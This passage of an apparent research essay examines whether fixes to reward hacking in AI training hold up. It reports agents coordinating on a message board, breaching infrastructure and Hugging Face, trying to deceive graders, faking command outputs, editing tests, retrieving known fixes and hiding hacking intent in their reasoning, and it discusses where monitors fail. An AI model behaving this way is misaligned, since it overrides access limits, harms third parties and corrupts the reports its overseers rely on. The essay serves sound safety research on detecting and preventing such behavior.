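The repair held for about two days, only about one of them after the evaluations resumed, but it faced a large amount of optimization pressure in that time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that tens of thousands of agents were launched in these evaluations. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

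The repair blocked particular paths, but agents could still do what the new channel required. METR notes that agents could post messages with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and that the store wasn't designed to keep its users apart. After the attack, OpenAI removed the store from this research environment, which removed both the channel and the ability it relied on.

The repair didn't change the policy either. The agents that found the new channel had been trained while the old one was working. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that probing of infrastructure had increased over part of the run. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. In another training task, an agent gained access to the hidden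 program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and earned the reward. Wolf and colleagues found a similar problem in small models, where a new reward model didn't always repair a policy that had learned to exploit the old one.

#### A check that did not exist

The evaluation, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and return a secret string, the flag, as proof. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how the flags were generated, so they could produce correct ones without breaking in. But they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject flags obtained without using the specified vulnerability. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, and the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had.

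The agents instead tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. METR concludes that this was the main reason they attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other runs. OpenAI says in its report that they were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR bases its view on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but it relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and says those agents were often unreliable. If METR is right, the agents targeted the systems around the grader partly because they believed the grader was hardened. A single incident can't show how often real hardening has this effect.

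Many of the tasks may also have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's internal evaluations contain 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Per task, they came up about 47 times as often as the rest. Lyu and colleagues had likewise found that exploits took hold only on problems where honest answers rarely earned reward. Removing the unsolved tasks might have reduced the hacking more than another patch to the store, because it would have reduced the pressure to look for other routes.

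Some barriers held at least until July 13, the end of the period METR studied. The agents never found a general way around the scorer they imagined, and METR didn't see them succeed in replacing the programs they were supposed to attack. They could edit log files inside their own containers, but some correctly concluded that these weren't the authoritative record. The attack on Hugging Face ended when the company cut off the agents' access.

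#### Who vouches for the sequence

METR's investigation confirms much of what happened after the evaluations resumed but almost nothing from before then, because nearly all its transcripts date from July 7 or later. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the July repair, including the claim that agents later used a separate and previously unknown vulnerability.

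The public account also changed as OpenAI released more information. Rogero, citing an earlier OpenAI presentation, wrote that the company didn't know about the activity until the crash in July. But OpenAI's technical report shows staff had noticed parts of it in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what they noticed as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

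### Whether fixes cause escalation

Rogero arranges cases like these, from different models at different companies, into a progression. In this progression, agents that can't find leaked answers on the web look for the test's source code, then for ways around restrictions on GitHub, then for copies on other sites, and in one case they resorted to cyberattacks. No single agent went through all these steps, and many of the attempts failed. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failures when Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answers.

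The OpenAI case is also only weak evidence that blocking a route causes escalation, because agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over the package store in June, before the July repair. The repair interrupted this escalation, and the agents resumed it by another route. The Qwen case is a clearer example of agents moving outward after a block, but those agents were using network access they legitimately had.

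Relocation and escalation require different defenses. A kernel that exploits a flaw in the timer wastes a training run and produces a false score, and a better timer can fix that. A better scorer would not have closed the path from OpenAI's package store to the internet. A developer who measures the margin only by attacking the grader doesn't learn how much margin the network boundary has, and a failure there can harm other companies.

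### Fixes that held, and how well they were tested

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that should be hard to exploit. Gaia2 tests agents on tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or ordering a cab. The verifier compares every action that changes the phone's state with the actions in a reference solution. Identifiers must match exactly, and actions must happen in a valid order and, where it matters, at the right time. A language model judges only flexible content, such as the text of a message, with added checks against hacking. A message that the judge wrongly accepts therefore earns no reward unless the other required actions are also correct.

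On 450 hand-labeled attempts, the full verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A language-model judge alone agreed 72% of the time, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct. These figures imply that about 300 of the attempts were wrong, and that the judge alone accepted about a third of those while the full verifier accepted only one or two. The full verifier is much more accurate on ordinary attempts, but as with Lyu and colleagues' judges, that doesn't show how well it would resist a policy trained against it.

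OpenAI makes the broadest claim of success, saying it has patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed. If so, repairs far outnumber the published failures. But the claim covers only hacks that OpenAI noticed, and the policy may have found new hacks to replace the patched ones. OpenAI doesn't say how many hacks it patched or how long it monitored each fix.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also tested a different kind of fix, running the model with the instructions and software from its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, this could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. Milder instructions have done much less in other tests. Rogero reproduces results from METR's 2025 article *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts at a task. Adding "Please do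 not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model not to reward hack lowered it only to 70%.

An instruction that works well on a finished model may stop working if training rewards breaking it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they could cheat on. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is therefore promising for deployed products but doesn't show that the same instructions would keep working throughout a training run.

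### What the published record leaves out

Failed repairs make better stories than successful ones, and this alone can distort the published record. Suppose developers make 100 repairs and 20 fail, but they notice only ten of the failures. The other 90 repairs, including the ten unnoticed failures, appear to have succeeded. If the developers publish half of the failures they notice and one in 30 of the apparent successes, the record will contain five failures and three apparent successes. The published failure rate would be 63%, while the true rate is 20%.

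Unnoticed hacking is a particular problem when developers rely on reading an agent's activity or reasoning. According to Rogero, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models penalized during training for visible signs of intent to hack could learn to hide the intent and keep hacking. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, models disguised hacks in their stated reasoning even though training gave them no goal of concealment. After training, one model could still identify the methods as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

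Records of actions can be unreliable too. METR found clear evidence of faked command outputs in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, and its automated search missed some known cases. The faked outputs it saw were small tests, but larger ones might have been harder to detect. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two reports may describe different logs, but their disagreement makes it unclear how well a clean transcript supports a claim that a fix held.

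Incentives also affect which failures become public. METR says it knew while drafting and editing its report that the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says nothing else important to those conclusions was redacted. Few repairs get even this much outside scrutiny, and neither the Qwen Team's blocker nor OpenAI's claim about its past patches has a comparable independent check.

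## Whether more capable policies exploit hardened rewards more

The Qwen Team's first repair failed only after its model had become more capable, and other hardened rewards might fail the same way. But stronger models exploit flawed rewards more in some experiments and less in others, partly because greater capability changes several things at once, and these changes can have opposing effects.

Let h be the probability that a policy solves a task honestly, a the probability that it can find an exploit the verifier accepts, and u the probability that it uses an exploit it could find. If the policy tries honest work first and turns to exploits only when that fails, the share of attempts that end in a rewarded exploit is

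$$e = (1-h)\,a\,u.$$

A more capable policy usually has a higher h, so it needs exploits less often, but it also has a higher a. Its u depends mostly on training and instructions. These invented values show how the effects can combine:

| Policy and task | h | a | u | Attempts that end in an exploit | Exploits among rewarded outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 20% | 10% | 50% | 4% | 17% |
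| Stronger policy, same task | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% | 23% |
| Strongest policy, same task | 95% | 90% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Strongest policy, harder task | 20% | 90% | 50% | 36% | 64% |

On a fixed task, exploitation rises and then falls as the policy improves. It jumps when the strongest policy gets a task it usually can't solve. Hardening acts mainly on a.

### Agents that know only the proxy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it dropped abruptly at a certain size.

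In one traffic simulation, the true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks let a car merge from a ramp onto the highway, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks keep it waiting on the ramp. Suppose ten cars each travel one kilometer. If the ramp car merges, all ten drive at 20 meters per second and take 50 seconds. If it waits ten minutes, the other nine can drive at 25 meters per second. The average speed during the wait rises to 22.5 meters per second, but the average commute doubles to 100 seconds.

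Pan and colleagues also tested longer training, finer control over the cars and better information about infections, each in one setting. All three lowered the true reward. In the last two tests, the proxy reward hardly changed, so a developer watching only the proxy would have missed the decline.

The type of flaw seemed to matter. Of the four proxies that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, only one led to a drop in true reward. Of the five that measured something different or covered only part of the problem, four did. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that adding a missing measurement may protect a reward better than adjusting its weights.

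These agents had no instructions and learned only from the proxy, so u was effectively 1. Honest behavior also scored lower than the exploit, so agents capable of it had no reason to choose it. The experiment therefore mostly measured a, which increased with capability. The rewards weren't hardened, so the experiment can't show how long a repair would last. But the abrupt drops suggest that a repair that works on one agent may fail on a slightly stronger one. Gao and colleagues found no such jump between two sizes of language model, whose scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

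### Programs that pass the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models build working software when their only feedback is a set of visible tests. The 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Each visible test covers one feature, while hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test does all three in one query.

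The benchmark defines the reward hacking gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each s is the share of tests passed. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the written specification, and a reference program passes both sets. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. It handled each feature in separate code, and the parts failed to share the information that a combined query needs.

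All the models came close to a perfect visible score. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although no model's gap reached zero. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. MMLU is a coarse measure because it doesn't require a model to write a large program or correct its own mistakes over many hours. Leading models also have similar MMLU scores, so small differences can change their ranking. Some of the models ran in different agent programs, which adds more variation. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points despite being one of the stronger systems.

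Zhao and colleagues found that few of the failures were deliberate exploits. Poor combinations of features and mishandled edge cases were much more common. A program with an accidental bug raises the gap as much as one built to cheat, so the smaller gaps of stronger models mainly reflect a higher h. They provide little evidence about how often those models would use a loophole they noticed.

One of the rare exploits was a larger version of the stored-answers trick. Asked to write a C compiler, Codex produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned their outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program discarded it and kept the table because the table had the higher visible score.

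Gaps were also larger on larger tasks. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search didn't reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task. Better tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but doesn't know what to fix.

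Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under continuous human supervision, using a suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler's gap on SpecBench's compiler task was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for unsupervised agents. Almost all of the compiler's gap came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, and the test suite included no such programs. The tests in the Lua example had the same flaw, since none of them had to stop with an error.

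### Tasks with no honest solution

In SpecBench, a more capable model can close the gap by writing better software. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed that option by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the instructions. For example, a task may ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The instructions tell the model to follow the written description and not to change the tests, so the model can pass only by cheating.

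Because h is zero for every model, differences in pass rate come only from a and u. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from public software. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is older and less capable.

The effect of instructions varied widely by task. On short programming problems with conflicting tests, strict instructions to stop and report the conflict cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under loose instructions and 54% under strict ones. Adding an option to end the task and ask for a human lowered the rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

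The models also differed in how they cheated. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used several methods, including programs that gave different answers to the same input on successive calls. Making the tests read-only was therefore especially effective against Opus 4.1 but left other exploits open. The same repair can work much better against one model than against another with a similar cheating rate. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

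Impossible tasks can't measure how often the models would cheat on tasks they could solve. They are still relevant to training because coding environments contain tasks with wrong or unclear tests, where an exploit may be the only way to earn reward.

### Looking up answers to solvable tasks

Models also cheat on tasks they can solve. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at maximum effort, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of changes to existing software. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It found most of these fixes on the web and others in the project's stored history.

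When Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If it had looked up fixes only when it couldn't solve the task, lookups would account for about 16% of its successes (14.1 of 87.1 points). The audited figure was 63%, which suggests that roughly three quarters of the lookups were on tasks the model could have solved without them. This estimate is rough, because the restrictions may also have hindered honest work and the model may have remembered some fixes from training, but need alone doesn't seem to explain the cheating.

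Jain also compared several models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. These are their scores at the highest effort setting shown for each:

| Model | Standard setup | Restricted setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
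| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Both honest ability and the benefit from leaks increased from Opus 4.6 to 4.8. The two GPT models showed no such increase. Composer had one of the larger differences, although it scored lower than most other models in the restricted setup.

The difference can be small even if a model looks up answers fairly often. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Datacurve, in which Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read answers from the project history in more than 12% of reviewed SWE-bench Pro runs. Yet Jain found that the restrictions changed Opus 4.6's score on that benchmark by less than a point. Both results could be correct if the model mostly looked up fixes it could have written itself.

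The leaks also don't explain most of the recent progress on the benchmark. OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% in Jain's restricted setup, which suggests that much of that rise reflects real ability, though OpenAI's scores may come from a different setup.

Opus 4.8 behaved very differently in *Coding or Cheating?*, which removed the answers from the environment and blocked the network. Across three attempts at each of 20 tasks, nearly all of the eight other models repeatedly tried to recover the fix. The closest Opus 4.8 came was inspecting installed packages on one task, which the paper considers ordinary engineering. The paper concludes that newer Claude models have stopped this kind of hacking, but Jain's audit of the same model contradicts that. The two studies used different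 instructions, tools and tasks, and *Coding or Cheating?* let agents read code but not change it. Evidently, u depends on the setup as well as the model.

*Coding or Cheating?* proposes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a poorly hardened reward could also raise u for later training. Closing a loophole doesn't necessarily remove the habit, since the other models kept searching where there was nothing to find.

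#### The measurement problem at METR

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating:

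| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so cheating must have been common on tasks where honest success is hard. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Other evidence led it to believe that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals in software ability, so the model's unusually high cheating rate didn't require unusually high capability.

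METR warns that it would also be hard to interpret a future model showing much less misbehavior, because the model may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. METR's independence was also limited because OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### The same loophole on harder tasks

Comparing different models changes several things at once. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead varied task difficulty while keeping the same exploits available. They gave language models text games and a simulated file system with planted exploits, such as a hidden file containing the solution or a bug in the game's code. The software recorded whether a model used one.

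The researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, a disk-moving puzzle harder by adding disks, and a sliding puzzle harder by shuffling it more. For most of the five models, the exploitation rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination had only ten runs, but the design provides good evidence for the effect of need because the model and the exploit stayed the same as difficulty changed. Thaman's experiment with longer coding tasks found the same pattern in all 13 models.

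Across models, exploitation had little relation to skill. Roth and colleagues also tested 12 models on 21 games and reported how often each model used an exploit and how often it won when it didn't. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.3. It falls to about 0.1 without Gemma 4 31B, which had the lowest win rate and the second-lowest exploitation rate. The win rate is an imperfect measure of skill, though, because models may have cheated in the games they were most likely to lose.

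A single average also hides large differences between exploits, since a model that avoids one may readily use another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs in 8% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 36%, but Gemini read an opponent's secret instructions in 34% of two-player runs, while Claude never did. When models remembered earlier games, those that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

### Why the studies disagree

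These studies give honest work different chances of success and count different behavior as exploitation:

| Study | Honest route | What counts as exploitation | Relation to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Possible, but often earns less | True reward falls while the proxy rises or holds steady | More exploitation in five of nine cases |
| Zhao and colleagues | Possible, but hard for large programs | Failing hidden tests after passing visible ones | Less, but never zero |
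| Zhong and colleagues | None | Passing an impossible task | Generally more, but less in newer Claude models |
| Jain | Often possible | Retrieving the fix, or losing score without access to it | More in newer Claude models, but not in GPT models |
| Roth and colleagues | Depends on difficulty | Using a planted exploit | Little relation across models |

SpecBench and ImpossibleBench conflict most clearly, but a single model could produce both results. A model that programs better writes a database that passes more hidden tests, and is also better at passing a test that no program can pass without cheating. The conflicting results across Claude generations are harder to explain this way. In ImpossibleBench the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, while Jain's results for later versions suggest the opposite trend. The studies cover different models and different exploits, and developers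 may have trained models against editing tests but not against searching the web for a fix.

Most of these rewards also had known loopholes, so the studies don't directly measure how well hardening works. Zeng and colleagues come closer, but they told their attackers to cheat, so their results are mainly about *a*. None of these studies raises a policy's capability step by step against one hardened verifier while measuring all three quantities.

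### A stronger verifier for the same policy

Developers can also vary the verifier's strength while keeping the policy fixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A language model acting as verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight.

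The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained one version with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of three leading models from different companies for evaluation only. On the original policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts matched on 92% of each.

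Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the last check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

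Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, differed in a similar way between policies trained with the weak and strong verifiers. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising at the final check, so the run was too short to show when it would start to fall. The true rates of wrong credit are probably higher than those measured, because a criterion counted as wrongly credited only if the whole panel rejected it.

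Both verifiers sometimes gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug's dose but leaving out a required warning. They also credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related but different idea. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. The stronger verifier made these loopholes less common without eliminating any of them.

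Increasing the policy's size to 14 or 32 billion parameters hardly changed the result with the weak verifier on medical questions. At all three sizes, the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Over this range, verifier quality mattered much more than policy size. The researchers didn't repeat the larger runs with the strong verifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger policy would use up its margin sooner.

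#### Detecting the peak

The weak verifier's own score kept rising to the end of training or close to it, so the developers couldn't use it to tell that quality had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues found another signal in the policy itself. They had the policy write ten answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same text without the rubric. The average log probability per token without the rubric, minus the average with it, is usually negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write that way unprompted.

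Under the weak verifier, this measure peaked in the middle of training and then leveled off or fell. In all four main runs, its peak was within 100 steps of the panel's. Developers could use it to stop early without running a panel, although four runs with one policy don't show how well it would work elsewhere.

#### What the rubric leaves out

A better verifier can't fix an incomplete rubric. After training with a stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained answers covered more required points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so its rising score can't be used to determine which judges were right. A developer who measured the margin only by the verifier's errors would miss this failure.

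### Verifiers that change during training

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a policy improves, and that developers must keep improving the verifier as the policy improves. The argument relies partly on Skalse and colleagues' theory, which doesn't show that training will always exploit an imperfect reward. The paper's experiments provide more specific evidence.

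After the Qwen Team reduced known leaks in its coding environments, attempts that involved altering tests or searching the project history passed less often than average. But attempts that retrieved a published solution still passed more often, at 72.3% compared with 60.0% overall, though they made up only 4.3% of attempts.

The team then added a monitor that read each attempt's commands, network access and edits. Attempts that matched a known shortcut received a penalty. After each stretch of training, another agent examined recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

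| Result | Without monitor | With updated monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by almost eight points, but the share of passes with no flagged shortcut rose by twenty. Without it, the total pass rate stayed high, but that share dropped sharply late in training. This suggests that the extra reward from shortcuts had led the policy to do less honest work.

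The Qwen Team used the same monitor to train the policy and to count its exploits, so any shortcut the monitor missed would appear as a clean pass. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on impossible SWE-bench tasks. The Qwen Team also compared the updated monitor with no monitor, rather than with one whose list stayed fixed, so its results support monitoring during training but don't show how much of the benefit came from updating the monitor.

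A verifier can also improve by getting better evidence. On website tasks, the Qwen Team found that when judges saw only code and screenshots, models could raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. With a judge that clicked through the working site, test scores were higher and code length stayed stable.

### What has to grow faster

Under the honest-first assumption, the formula at the start of this section gives a condition for keeping exploits below a share s of rewarded outputs:

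$$a\,u \le \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

The last fraction is the odds of honest success. On tasks that the policy solves honestly 80% of the time, exploits stay below 5% of rewarded outputs as long as a·u is below 21%. On tasks that it solves honestly 20% of the time, a·u must stay below 1.3%, a limit sixteen times stricter.

A verifier can become safer without changing if the tasks stay the same. If a new model doubles the odds of honest success but is only 50% more likely to find and use an exploit, honest success grows faster than exploitation and the margin widens. The strongest policy in the invented example shows this effect, which may account for part of the improvement in SpecBench.

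Developers rarely keep training on the same tasks, though. Algorithms such as GRPO learn nothing from a task on which every attempt passes, so developers replace solved tasks with harder ones. If they keep honest success near 20%, the limit on a·u stays at 1.3%, and improvements to the verifier must offset any increase in the policy's ability or tendency to exploit it. If a new model found and used exploits three times as often, developers would have to block two thirds of them to keep the same margin.

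The verifier doesn't need to be more capable than the policy overall. Zeng and colleagues used a weaker model to harden graders against stronger attackers, though with limited success when the attackers could read the graders' source code. Removing a permission or every copy of an answer can also keep exploitation low as the policy improves. But where the verifier has to judge open-ended work, its ability to detect exploits must improve at least as fast as the policy's ability to produce them.

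The ability to solve tasks honestly also protects less against reward exploitation when a policy takes shortcuts it doesn't need. Under the honest-first assumption, lookups would make up about 16% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro, but the audit found 63%. If a policy does this, developers have to block the shortcut or train the policy not to use it, even on tasks it can already solve.
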